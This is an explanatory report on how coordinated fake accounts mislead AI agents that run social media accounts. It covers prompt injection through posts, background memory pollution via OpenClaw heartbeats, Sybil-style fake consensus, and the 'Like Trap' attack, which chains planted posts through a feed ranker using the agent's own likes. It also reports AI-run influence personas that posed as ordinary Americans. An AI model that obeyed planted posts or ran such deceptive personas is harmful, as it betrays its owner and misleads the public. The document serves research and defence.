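# Coordinated Fake Accounts and the Manipulation of AI Agents on Social Networks

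## AI agents on social feeds and the signals fake accounts can falsify

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act (read, post, like, send, buy) as well as answer. Some people now let an agent run their social network accounts. The agent reads a feed, the list of posts that the platform shows to one account. Software called a ranking system decides which posts appear in the feed and in what order. The agent infers from the feed what is going on, what other people think about it and whom to listen to.

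Coordinated fake accounts pose as separate participants but serve one operator. They use false signals to try to influence an AI agent, called the target agent. A false signal is anything in a feed that misstates what others think, do or know, such as an invented fact or a bought like.

### The agents that read feeds

Personal agents are the most exposed. The best known is OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work in its owner's accounts. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) lists what owners delegate to such agents: sorting and sending email, keeping calendars and, where the owner permits it, reading and writing files or running commands. Owners can also delegate their social media accounts. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) note that X publishes official resources for people who want an AI agent to manage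 their account, and that third-party software lets agents like and unlike posts.

Platforms also run their own agents. On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok in a thread and get a public reply. When a platform agent is misled, it repeats its mistake to everyone who asks, whereas a misled personal agent acts with its owner's permissions. The platform has the advantage of holding sign-up and traffic data about the accounts in a thread, while a personal agent has access only to what those accounts display.

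### One visit to a feed

A personal agent's visit usually starts with a heartbeat, a timer that makes the agent check a platform at intervals without being asked. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of login. At each heartbeat, the program sends the model a standing prompt to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. The joining instructions for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, added an entry to this checklist. The software developer Willison observed on his weblog that the entry had the agent fetch a page from Moltbook's site every four hours or more and follow the instructions on it. According to Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party guide, the agent then checks private messages, checks the feed, considers posting, and finally explores, upvotes and comments. No person needs to take part, and by default OpenClaw does not send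 the result of a heartbeat to an outside channel where the owner might read it.

A ranking system picks the posts before the agent reads any of them. Commercial platforms don't disclose their exact methods, but Xing and colleagues list popularity among the factors in use, along with the similarity between a post and the reader's interests. Fake accounts can therefore make a post look popular by falsifying its engagement counts (likes, shares, views and comments). Bought likes may lift a planted post, one the attacker wrote for the target agent to see, into the feed. If the agent sees the count beside the post, it may also take the number as a sign of public approval.

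The chosen posts then enter the model's context, the text it works from when it produces its next output. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw assembles this context at each wake-up from plain text files describing the agent's character, tools and memory. Whatever the agent fetches is added to the context. Three more things can be false at this point.

- The claim itself may be false, which takes only one account.
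- The number of people who seem to hold it may be false. Twenty accounts that repeat a claim in twenty wordings create apparent agreement: several accounts saying the same thing, whether or not they have independent grounds.
- The identity of the speaker may be false. A profile can describe a nurse, a local resident or somebody else's AI agent, and the target agent has only the profile to go by. On Moltbook, Tran writes, there were few reliable cues to whether an account belonged to an agent, a human or an impersonator.

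An operator can also fake popularity and authority without a second account, through the wording of a single post. The cues that Xing and colleagues wrote into their planted posts included a short remark that an idea was widely adopted and a sentence that signalled expertise.

The agent then likes something, replies, or uses a tool, and its likes become data for the ranking system. In the system that Xing and colleagues analysed, a simplified version of the one in the simulated network OASIS, each like raises the score of posts that resemble the agent's recent likes. An operator who gets the agent to like a few harmless-looking posts can therefore change what it sees on later visits. The agent did like those posts, but the ranking system uses the likes as a description of what the owner cares about, and that description is false.

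An agent may also retain some of what it reads after the visit ends. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the program saves to disk. A long-term memory file loads at the start of every session, and daily notes from today and yesterday load when the owner starts a fresh one. By default, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation with the agent. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes how a post that the agent reads in the background can therefore enter the shared context, pass into long-term memory and affect later answers, even though the owner never saw it. The experiments used OpenClaw as it stood on 24 January 2026. A later update dealt with heartbeat turns that stayed in the main transcript, but the paper argues that the broader risk remains as long as background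 reading and conversation share a context. OpenClaw now also prevents material it has recorded as untrusted from being promoted into long-term memory.

Some of these false signals are harder to catch than others. An agent can ignore engagement counts, and it can check a false claim against a source outside the platform if it has a search tool and uses it. Apparent agreement is harder to catch, because an agent that carefully reads more of the feed only finds more of the operator's accounts. The agent also has no obvious reason to doubt its own likes.

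### Persuasion and prompt injection

Fake accounts can influence an agent through persuasion or prompt injection. In persuasion, the agent comes to believe something false because it treats misleading posts as evidence, such as claims that a product is safe or that most users favour a proposal. In prompt injection, the agent obeys instructions in text that it should only read, such as a post telling it to follow an account or send a file. Tran defines injection as content crafted so that a model treats it as instructions or lets it override the intended task.

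Prompt injection is possible because the owner's instructions and strangers' posts reach the model as text in the same context. A single post can be enough to inject an instruction. Extra accounts help an attacker get that post in front of more agents, but repeating the instruction from many accounts does little to make an agent more likely to follow it. The damage depends on the agent's tools. According to Tran, an attacker may gain whatever permissions the agent already had, including access to inboxes, calendars, files and connected services.

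Coordinated fake accounts are especially useful for persuasion, because a claim can become more convincing when more accounts repeat it. Persuasion can also work on an agent that is immune to prompt injection and never follows instructions in posts. Such an agent still has to read posts for information, because that is why its owner sent it to the network, and it could conclude from forty staged recommendations that a bad plug-in was good. A filter that looks for forbidden commands would find nothing to block in those posts.

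Real cases can mix the routes. Tran cites a practice that researchers at Microsoft named "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which injected text makes an assistant persistently recommend one company. The attacker uses injection, and the owner receives slanted advice. Moltbook's heartbeat blurred the distinction in another way, because the owner had told the agent in advance to follow instructions from a web page. The agent was obeying that page by design, and Willison worried about what would happen if the site's owner turned hostile or somebody broke into the site.

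### Why counting accounts fails: the Sybil attack

The general problem is older than AI agents on social media. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by appearing under many identities at once. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central server. Such systems use redundancy for protection, such as by storing a file on several remote machines so that one bad machine cannot destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine using several names.

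Douceur distinguished entities (the actual participants) from identities (the names under which they appear) and asked how a participant could be sure that two identities belong to different entities. Without a trusted authority, the participant can only test each identity itself or accept identities that others vouch for. Four short proofs show how both methods fail.

When identities are tested directly, the only convincing test is a task that one entity could not do alone under two names, such as solving two hard puzzles in a limited time. But the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it under ρ identities, even when everyone takes it at the same moment. If participants take it at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass it under any number of new names.

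Having accepted identities vouch for new ones works no better. Suppose a system treats an identity as genuine once q accepted identities have vouched for it. A group of q attackers can then vouch for as many invented identities as it likes, and so can a smaller group with enough computing power to pass for q. If the honest participants do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even a single attacker with minimal resources can get multiple identities accepted. It can split |C| honest participants into groups of q and present a different identity to each group, which gives it |C|/q accepted identities, rounded down. With 1,000 honest participants and 50 required vouchers, it gets 20. When each bad participant presents g identities, a system that can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad participants. If the limit is one third and g is 20, one bad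 participant in sixty is enough to reach it.

Likes, followers and supportive replies are all endorsements by accounts, so a rule that counts them counts accounts, whether real or fake. Suppose an agent believes whichever answer most replies in a thread support, and 14 real people give the right answer while 6 give a wrong one. An operator with nine fake accounts can make the wrong answer win by 15 to 14. A stricter threshold only increases the number of fake accounts the operator needs.

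Fake accounts can also mislead an agent that weighs evidence by probability. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on a claim and doubles them for each account that supports it. Ten independent witnesses would justify odds of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they count as at most one witness, and the odds should be no higher than 2 to 1. If the operator would have posted the same thing whether or not it was true, the odds should stay even. The agent reaches 1,024 to 1 in all three cases because it assumes the accounts are independent, which the posts alone cannot confirm.

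Douceur proved his result for systems without a central authority. A social platform is a central authority, so the proof does not make defence impossible there. It implies that an agent which counts accounts is only as safe as the platform's checks on who may open one. Douceur's unlimited supply of identities also depends on resources that the attacker can reuse. If each account requires a new fee or a phone number that works only once, the attacker can create only as many accounts as they can afford.

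### The supply of fake accounts

Fake engagement is cheap. Since 2019 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has regularly bought it to test how platforms respond. In the latest round, from September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts published 126 posts of their own on seven platforms and bought reactions from ten commercial sellers (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). They received 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, which they traced to 30,011 fake accounts. The report gives the same figure, €252, for this purchase and for a parallel test with advertisements, so the exact unit price is unclear, though the rough scale of the expense is clear. A ready-made account cost 1.3 euro cents on X and less than one cent on Instagram. At the X price, the nine accounts that overturned the imaginary thread above would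 cost about 12 cents.

Five weeks after the purchase, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Removal rates ranged from 96% on the Russian network VKontakte and 82% on X to 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok. On VKontakte, the likes and comments of deleted accounts stayed up. For an agent, the timing may matter more than the final rate. Sellers delivered about three quarters of the order within 72 hours, and an agent with a 30-minute heartbeat could read the inflated numbers more than a thousand times before the five-week check.

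These accounts are mostly simple ones that like, follow and comment. Holding conversations under thousands of names used to take thousands of hours of human work. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a policy paper later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that language models remove this limit. They define a swarm as a set of AI-run personas, controlled by one adversary, that coordinate in real time, adapt to each community, test variants of a message against the reactions they get and stay active around the clock. Because each persona writes differently and keeps its own hours, detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts find less. The harm they put first is "synthetic consensus", in which coordinated personas seem to be independent people who agree. They add that group judgement beats individual judgement only when the judgements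 are independent. The paper offers a forecast and an argument but no experiment of its own, and nearly all the victims it considers are human. The exception is future language models, which may learn from the swarm's posts in training. An agent on a feed can be affected without retraining, because the same posts enter its context within the hour.

Part of the forecast has since come true. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on freely available Chinese models. The Indian Express ran a shortened version of the story as *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, and nearly 80,000 people followed them in the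 first half of the year. Most of the story relies on the word of US officials and researchers. According to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), they considered the campaigns relatively crude, but among the first in which agents on Chinese models did nearly all the work. One Israeli company, IntelEye, called its part a safety experiment. According to *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, a co-founder said that the firm had bought 10,000 accounts, about 1,000 of them active, and that the accounts had limited success in engaging users.

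All of these campaigns targeted people, and their effect on people is uncertain. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns move public opinion at all. Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, with no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. The same methods may affect AI agents differently, so neither the alarm nor the doubt about these campaigns necessarily applies to agents. An operator trying to sway an election has to reach millions of readers, most of whom will never see the posts, while an operator targeting one agent has to reach only that agent's feed, which the agent's own likes can help fill.

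## How planted posts can take over an agent's feed: the mathematics of ranking

Xing and colleagues analyzed ranking systems that compare each post with the reader's profile and with the posts the reader has liked. They worked out when an attacker can use an agent's likes to lead it, step by step, from posts that suit its owner to posts that would never otherwise reach its feed.

### How a like changes the next feed

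Such a system first uses a language model to convert the owner's profile description and every post into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent what each text is about. An embedding works like an arrow, and texts about similar things have arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

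The system then gives each post a score:

score = similarity to the profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

By default, the average covers the last five likes. If the account has not liked anything yet, the score is the post's similarity to the profile. Likes can at most double that score, which happens when a post matches all five recent likes perfectly.

Suppose post A has a profile similarity of 0.80 and post B has 0.70. On a new account, A ranks higher. Now the agent likes five posts that each have a similarity of 0.90 to B but only 0.60 to A. B's score becomes 0.70 × 1.90 = 1.33 and A's becomes 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28, so B now ranks higher even though the profile has not changed. If the agent then likes B and posts like it, those likes replace older ones in the last five, and the next posts of the same kind score even higher.

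The system puts the 100 highest-scoring posts into a candidate pool and draws ten of them at random for the feed. A planted post that reaches the pool has a 10% chance of appearing in a given feed. With ten planted posts in the pool, the chance that at least one appears is about two in three, so an attacker needs a supply of similar posts.

### The conditions for a successful chain

The attacker publishes all the planted posts at once, as a chain with several stages. Posts in the first stage are very close to the owner's profile, and those in each later stage are a little further from it. The attacker needs to know the profile, which is often public, but not which model runs the agent or how many posts the platform holds.

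The planted posts compete with clean posts, meaning everything the attacker did not write. Before the agent has liked anything, a planted post gets into the pool only if its profile similarity is higher than σ⋆, the profile similarity of the lowest-ranked clean post that gets in.

Likes favour the chain because the planted posts all differ from the profile in the same direction, while clean posts differ from it in many directions. Suppose the profile describes a nurse who runs marathons. Clean posts might be about hospital pay, running shoes or shift work, while the planted posts might all lean towards one brand of supplement. A like for one planted post therefore helps the next planted post much more than it helps most clean posts. A clean post at the cut has a similarity of only about σ⋆ × σ<sub>n</sub> to a liked post from stage n, where σ<sub>n</sub> is that stage's similarity to the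 profile. Two neighbouring planted posts can have a similarity close to 1.

Xing and colleagues prove that the ranking system will keep selecting the planted posts if four conditions hold:

- The first stage is closer to the profile than σ⋆, so its posts get into the pool without help from any likes.
- The posts within each stage closely resemble one another.
- Each stage is similar enough to the next. The similarity between a post in stage n and a post in stage n+1 must be at least σ⋆(1 + σ⋆σ<sub>n</sub>)/σ<sub>n+1</sub> − 1.
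- The profile similarity of the last stage is no lower than a floor, σ<sub>min</sub> = σ⋆/(2 − σ⋆²).

The proof also assumes that the agent likes the planted posts it sees, that the feed shows the whole pool, and that clean posts are scattered evenly around the profile.

The third condition comes from comparing two scores. If σ⋆ = 0.80 and the agent's recent likes are all planted posts with a profile similarity of 0.75, the clean post at the cut scores 0.80 × (1 + 0.80 × 0.75) = 1.28. For the attacker's next stage, with a profile similarity of 0.70, to score at least as much, 0.70 × (1 + x) must be at least 1.28, where x is the similarity between neighbouring planted posts. So x must be at least about 0.83. Without the likes, the planted post would score 0.70 and lose to the clean post's 0.80.

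The floor comes from the same comparison at the end of the chain. When all the recent likes come from the last stage, another post from that stage has a similarity of nearly 1 to them, so its score is about twice its profile similarity, σ<sub>M</sub>. The clean post scores σ⋆(1 + σ⋆σ<sub>M</sub>). The two scores are equal when σ<sub>M</sub> = σ⋆/(2 − σ⋆²), which is about 0.59 if σ⋆ is 0.80. Below that value, the planted post ranks below the clean one even when all the recent likes favour it.

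Xing and colleagues give an example of a five-stage chain in which σ⋆ is 0.80. Putting its values into the third condition shows how the demands grow along the chain:

| Stage | Similarity to the profile | Similarity needed with the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | none |
| 2 | 0.8225 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.7275 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

An attacker cannot go directly from a post whose similarity to the profile is 0.87 to one at 0.68. The two posts would need a similarity to each other of more than 0.99, but the highest possible at those distances from the profile is about 0.95. Adding one intermediate stage, at 0.775, is enough to make the chain possible.

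The number of stages needed rises without limit as the target approaches the floor, but the estimate of that number is rough. The formula in the main text of *The Like Trap* gives five stages for this example, while a version in the appendix that includes a logarithm gives three.

The floor also depends on how well the clean posts match the owner's profile. If σ⋆ is 0.90 instead of 0.80, the floor rises from 0.59 to 0.76, and the chain can't move as far from the profile. A large platform has more posts on any subject than a small simulation, so its hundredth-best match is probably closer to the profile, and the chain may not get as far as it does in the example.

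### The test with six models

Xing and colleagues tested the chain on 50 user profiles from the simulated network OASIS. Over 400 rounds, each agent read from a pool of 2,000 clean posts and 200 planted ones, with 40 planted posts for each of five stages. In each round, the agent saw ten posts and could like several. The system then removed the liked posts from the candidates.

The stages appeared in the intended order. In the first 100 rounds, the GPT-5.4-nano agent mostly liked posts from the first two stages, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that. The table gives averages per profile. "Admitted through likes" counts the planted posts that entered the candidate pool even though their profile similarity alone would have kept them out.

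| Model | First round with five last-stage posts in the feed | Admitted through likes | Of these, liked | Like rate, planted posts | Like rate, clean posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 208.6 | 48.9 | 31.9 | 9.0–13.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 233.8 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 7.3–10.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222.4 | 68.3 | 57.0 | 12.1–18.4% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 187.7 | 47.7 | 35.4 | 12.1–12.9% | 12.2% |
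| Llama 3.1 8B | 247.2 | 54.6 | 36.6 | 6.5–8.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 178.5 | 57.3 | 44.2 | 20.1–30.1% | 16.2% |

Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts got into the pool only because of what the agent had liked before, which is the best evidence for the mechanism.

The first column shows that last-stage posts first filled half the feed after 179 to 247 rounds on average, but it does not show that they kept that share. There were only 40 last-stage posts, so even if all of them were in the pool of 100, a random draw of ten would contain four on average, and getting five depended on chance. Planted posts from all the stages together could fill much more of the feed.

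The exact timing is also uncertain. The main comparison gives 208.6 rounds for GPT-5.4-nano, but two other tables give 185.0 for the same default setting, although the counts of admitted and liked posts match. Across four other collections of about 2,500 posts each, tested with ten of the profiles, the average ranged from 146 to 237 rounds for GPT-5.4-nano and from 163 to 262 for GPT-5.4-mini.

The planted posts did not have to be unusually attractive. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro liked them about as often as clean posts, and the chain still worked. An agent that likes posts at an ordinary rate gives the ranking system enough likes to favor the planted posts, if the planted posts resemble one another and the clean posts do not.

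### What speeds the chain up or slows it down

The researchers also changed one part of the set-up at a time, mostly with GPT-5.4-nano. When the ranking system gave likes more weight, the later stages appeared sooner. A longer like history delayed them slightly, because old likes kept favouring the earlier stages. Results were reasonably consistent across three embedding models, so an attacker may not need to know which one the platform uses.

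Distance from the profile also mattered. When Xing and colleagues moved the chain further away, the average time for a stage to fill half the feed rose from 74 rounds to between 121 and 149. Likes brought an average of 20 of the 40 last-stage posts into the pool in the default setting, but only 13 to 16 when the last stage was further out. These results are consistent with a floor but don't show where it is. In the five-stage example, even the most distant setting would put the last stage at 0.60, just above the calculated floor of 0.59.

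The attack did not always need a chain. Posts from the last stage alone reached 40 of the 50 profiles, compared with all 50 when there were more stages. The planted posts resembled some clean posts, so an agent that liked those clean posts was already helping the attacker. The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the attack to work, so a platform could not rule it out by showing that one of them fails.

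The agent had no memory in the main runs. In a separate test, Xing and colleagues showed it the last one, two, five or ten posts it had liked. The number of posts mattered less than how the agent was instructed to use them. An agent that preferred posts similar to those it had liked moved along the chain faster, while one that preferred variety moved more slowly, and its likes brought far fewer planted posts into its pool. An owner who asks an agent to keep up with favourite subjects may therefore make the attack easier.

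### The replay with OpenClaw

Xing and colleagues also replayed the planted posts to an OpenClaw agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent went through 400 simulated rounds for each of the 50 profiles and could only like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing. Planted posts again took up a large share of its feed. The paper shows these results in a chart, without the measurements in the table above.

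The effect persisted in the replay even though OpenClaw gave the model different instructions and tools from those in the main test. The replay is weaker evidence about ordinary use of OpenClaw, because the researchers started a new session every round and the agent lost its earlier reasoning. A real OpenClaw agent can carry material from one visit to the next.

The simulation does not estimate how long the attack would take on a real platform. If an agent read one feed at every 30-minute heartbeat, 179 to 247 rounds would take about four to five days. At Moltbook's four-hour interval, they would take 30 to 41 days.

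### What the model leaves out

Xing and colleagues removed other users, popularity and the age of posts from the ranking to isolate the effect of likes. The simulator's design, as published in *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), includes some of these. It multiplies a post's similarity to the user by a factor for recency and another for the author's follower count. This formula has no separate term for likes, so Xing and colleagues probably took that term from the simulator's code. CAMEL-AI, which maintains OASIS, also documents other ranking options, including a random one and one modelled on Reddit.

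Ranking by recency could break the chain. In the formula from Yang and colleagues, the recency factor starts at 1 and reaches zero when a post is about 172 time units old. If one unit were one round, last-stage posts published at the start would score zero before the point when they usually filled half the feed. On a live platform, new clean posts would also arrive in the meantime. An attacker could respond by publishing the later stages later, but the attacker in *The Like Trap* publishes everything once and never adjusts.

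An attacker with many fake accounts could use them to supply followers and likes, both of which can raise a post's rank. In the same formula, an author's followers make no difference below about 1,000, while a million followers double the score. OASIS ranks posts from accounts that a user follows by number of likes.

The attack in *The Like Trap* needs many planted posts, but the ranking doesn't depend on who wrote them, so one account could publish all 200. Spreading them over many accounts might make the attack harder to notice, and bought likes might speed it up, but the experiments test neither possibility.

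Xing and colleagues also note that other ranking methods have different weaknesses. Some platforms recommend posts by following links in a network of users and posts, or by training a model to predict what a user will want next. An attacker might corrupt such a model's training data, but the floor and the conditions above would not apply to it.

### Shilling: distorting recommendations for everyone

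Fake accounts play a larger part in an older attack called shilling. Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) describes the motive, which is to make a recommendation system recommend a producer's goods more often than a competitor's. The producer does this by creating fake user profiles with invented ratings, reviews or likes.

If a shop simply averages its ratings, an attacker can use a plain Sybil attack, posting enough five-star ratings from fake accounts to raise the average that every visitor sees.

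Most recommendation systems look for users with similar tastes and recommend to one what the others liked, so a fake profile has to resemble the real users it is meant to influence. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), a fake profile usually contains ratings of ordinary items as camouflage, along with a rating of the item the attacker wants to promote or demote. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the bandwagon attack, in which fake profiles give top ratings to popular items. Many real users like those items too, so the system treats them and the fake profiles as having similar tastes.

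Attackers do not need much information or many accounts. O'Mahony and colleagues (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings in the system. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) assumes an attacker who cannot see inside the system and works from real users' public ratings. Attackers typically inject a small number of profiles, such as 50, because more profiles improve the result but raise the risk of detection. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that a single well-designed profile can be enough. Researchers have also successfully attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp in experiments.

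Shilling adds fake users to the data the system uses to make recommendations for everyone, and it works even if the people who receive those recommendations do nothing. The Like Trap works through the target agent's own likes and leaves other users' data unchanged, so it affects only that agent's feed and fails if the agent likes nothing from the chain. A platform can look for shilling by searching for suspicious accounts, but in the Like Trap, the likes that cause the damage come from a genuine account.

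An operator could use fake accounts to promote the first planted posts, then rely on the agent's likes to bring in the rest. Xing and colleagues mention shilling as related work but do not test this combination.

### Does a real feed respond to an agent's likes?

All of this depends on the ranking system using likes. The closest evidence from a live platform comes from *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), which ran AI-controlled accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. Of the 1,120 planned accounts, 826 ran and the rest failed verification. For each post, GPT-4o chose whether the account would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

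The accounts used 14 personas, each with a fixed age, home, education and political outlook. Every account split its time between X's For You feed, which a ranking system assembles, and the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts chronologically. Morosini and colleagues then compared how often certain kinds of post appeared in the two feeds.

For left-leaning accounts, toxic posts were 80% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, while left-leaning posts were about equally common in both. For right-leaning accounts, left-leaning posts were 17% less common in the For You feed, and the frequency of toxic posts did not differ significantly between the feeds. Nobody told X the accounts' politics. Its ranking system may have responded to their behaviour or to other differences between the personas, such as age and location.

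The For You feed also changed as the accounts became active. Left-leaning posts were 22% less common there than in the Following feed on the first day, but only 6% less common over the first week. Morosini and colleagues think the ranking system was probably adjusting to each account's behaviour. The averages then stayed almost the same for the rest of the study, so there was no sign of a feed drifting steadily in one direction. But nobody was planting posts, and the categories were broad, so a feed could move from one political subject to another without changing the share of political posts.

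None of these results isolates the effect of likes, because the researchers did not compare accounts that liked posts with otherwise identical accounts that did not. Accounts with the same persona received the same instructions, and the researchers varied only the age, gender or location that X could see. Each account had also chosen whom to follow before the study began, which gave X another clue to its interests.

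Likes were also rare, making up 5.8% of the accounts' actions, or about 17 per account over the whole study. The accounts opened replies about ten times as often. A simulated agent that liked one post in ten would reach 17 likes in 17 rounds, long before the last stage of the chain usually filled half its feed. If an agent on X liked posts as rarely as these accounts did, the attack would take much longer than an estimate based on the number of visits alone.

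Commercial ranking systems also combine likes with other information. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on surveys of what users find interesting. Facebook modestly boosts videos that the model predicts a user will enjoy and demotes the rest. An extra signal of this kind can reduce the influence of likes, and in the simulation, reducing that influence slowed the later stages. X has published the source code of its ranking system, but Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify how the system behaves without the trained model and the data it uses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the code alone how far a single like moves an agent's feed.

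## Simulated feeds: how they are built and what they can show

A simulated feed is an artificial social network, closed to the public, in which the experimenter controls the posts, the accounts and the ranking. Researchers can use one to measure the effect of a single like.

Testing an attack on a live platform would deceive bystanders. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, argue that this constraint favours bad actors, who can try any trick on real people while researchers who want to build defences cannot. A simulation has no bystanders to deceive, can record every post that each agent saw, and lets the experimenter run the same network again without the attack.

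Repeat runs are especially useful for studying coordinated fake accounts. A real campaign may post more than a lone account, reach more readers and choose its targets better. Usman and Williamson point out in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) that observation alone cannot separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having several accounts.

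### How OASIS works

Xing and colleagues took their user profiles and ranking system from OASIS, the most widely reused of the simulators described here. The campaign experiments in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) also use OASIS, but they add communication channels and group memory because the standard version gives agents no way to collude.

The environment server is a database that takes the place of the platform. It holds tables of users, posts, comments and relationships, such as who follows whom. Another table lists the posts the ranking system has picked for each user, and a trace table records every user's full history of actions. Experimenters can fill the database with invented accounts or data from real ones.

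Besides the interest-based ranking that Xing and colleagues simplified, which is modelled on X, OASIS has one modelled on Reddit that uses votes and age. Yang and colleagues give the Reddit formula as:

score = log<sub>10</sub>(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × t / 45,000

Here u is the number of upvotes, d is the number of downvotes, and t is the time of posting in seconds since a fixed date in 2005. The sign is 1 if there are more upvotes than downvotes, −1 if there are fewer, and 0 if they are equal.

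The logarithm makes early votes count most. A post with a lead of ten upvotes ranks level with a post that has a lead of one and is 12.5 hours newer. A lead of a hundred offsets another 12.5 hours. The first vote matters even more, because a post with no lead scores zero, while a lead of one adds the whole time term. On a quiet feed ranked this way, an operator could greatly change the order of posts with a dozen fake accounts.

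Each agent is a language model with a profile, a memory and a set of possible actions. Its memory includes posts it has seen, with their like and comment counts, and its own earlier actions and the reasons for them. The original paper lists 21 actions, including posting, reposting, following, muting, searching and doing nothing. The current software has 23, according to its PyPI download page, *camel oasis*. At each step, which represents three minutes, a component called the time engine selects which agents act, using 24 probabilities per agent, one for each hour of the day.

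Yang and colleagues ran OASIS with up to a million agents, but most of them did very little. The largest run covered 60 steps, or three simulated hours, and took up to a week on 24 A100 graphics processors. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of waking at each step, so on average it woke less than once. A run like this can show how a story spreads through a crowd, but it is much less useful for studying a target agent that reads its feed at every heartbeat for days.

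### One round of an attack

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether five fake accounts can convince a target agent that an unsafe plug-in is safe. One round in OASIS could go as follows:

1. The time engine wakes the target agent, the fake accounts and some ordinary accounts.
2. The fake accounts publish planted posts and like one another's.
3. The ranking system scores the posts and picks some for the target agent.
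4. The target agent's model receives these posts with their like counts, along with its profile and memory. It chooses an action and writes down a reason.
5. The server adds the action to the database, where it can affect what other agents see in later rounds.

The experimenter can then look up which planted posts the ranking system recommended to the target agent and what the agent did. The database does not contain the agent's opinion, so the experimenter has to ask for it. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues did this with a questionnaire every ten steps. A reply that the other participants cannot see is a private answer.

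The control run has the same profiles, network, model and clean posts, but no fake accounts. If the target agent recommends the plug-in only when the fake accounts are present, the attack is the likely cause.

However, a single pair of runs is weak evidence because language models choose their words partly at random, and once one post differs, every later reaction can differ too. Usman and Williamson fix the random seed of each request and repeat each comparison across models, topics and seeds. They count a matched set of runs as one observation, regardless of how many posts it contains, because the posts in a run influence one another.

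The control must also suit the question. A control run without the fake accounts lacks their posts, likes and apparent agreement, so comparing against it measures the effect of the whole attack. Usman and Williamson test whether four accounts persuade better than one by using matched exposure, in which both conditions deliver the same number of attacker impressions (an impression is one post shown to one reader).

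### Three other testbeds

Other researchers have built testbeds to study different questions. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied how fact-checking affects the spread of false news. Puelma Touzel and colleagues simulated an election on a real server running Mastodon, open-source software for a social network similar to X. *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) modelled what happens when attackers poison the comments under a trending topic.

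| Testbed | Agents in published runs | What determines the feed | Simulated time | Source of false signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 100 to about 1 million | Interests and follows, or votes and age | Steps of three minutes | Added by the experimenter |
| MOSAIC | 50, with up to two more per step | Follows, recency and engagement | 40 steps | False news, about 10% of posts |
| Mastodon testbed | 20 or 100 | The Mastodon server | 24 hours in half-hour steps | One agent told to mislead voters |
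| TrendSim | Up to 1,000 | One shared page, with comments ranked by likes | Up to 16 hours | 10%, 30% or 50% of participants |

The Mastodon testbed has the most realistic platform, because its agents post, follow and reply through working social media software. A simulated day with 20 agents took under two and a half hours to run and cost 10 dollars. The simulation was set in a fictional town where two candidates, Bill and Bradley, were running for mayor, and the agents answered a survey at every step. In one condition, a single agent used disinformation to try to win votes for Bill.

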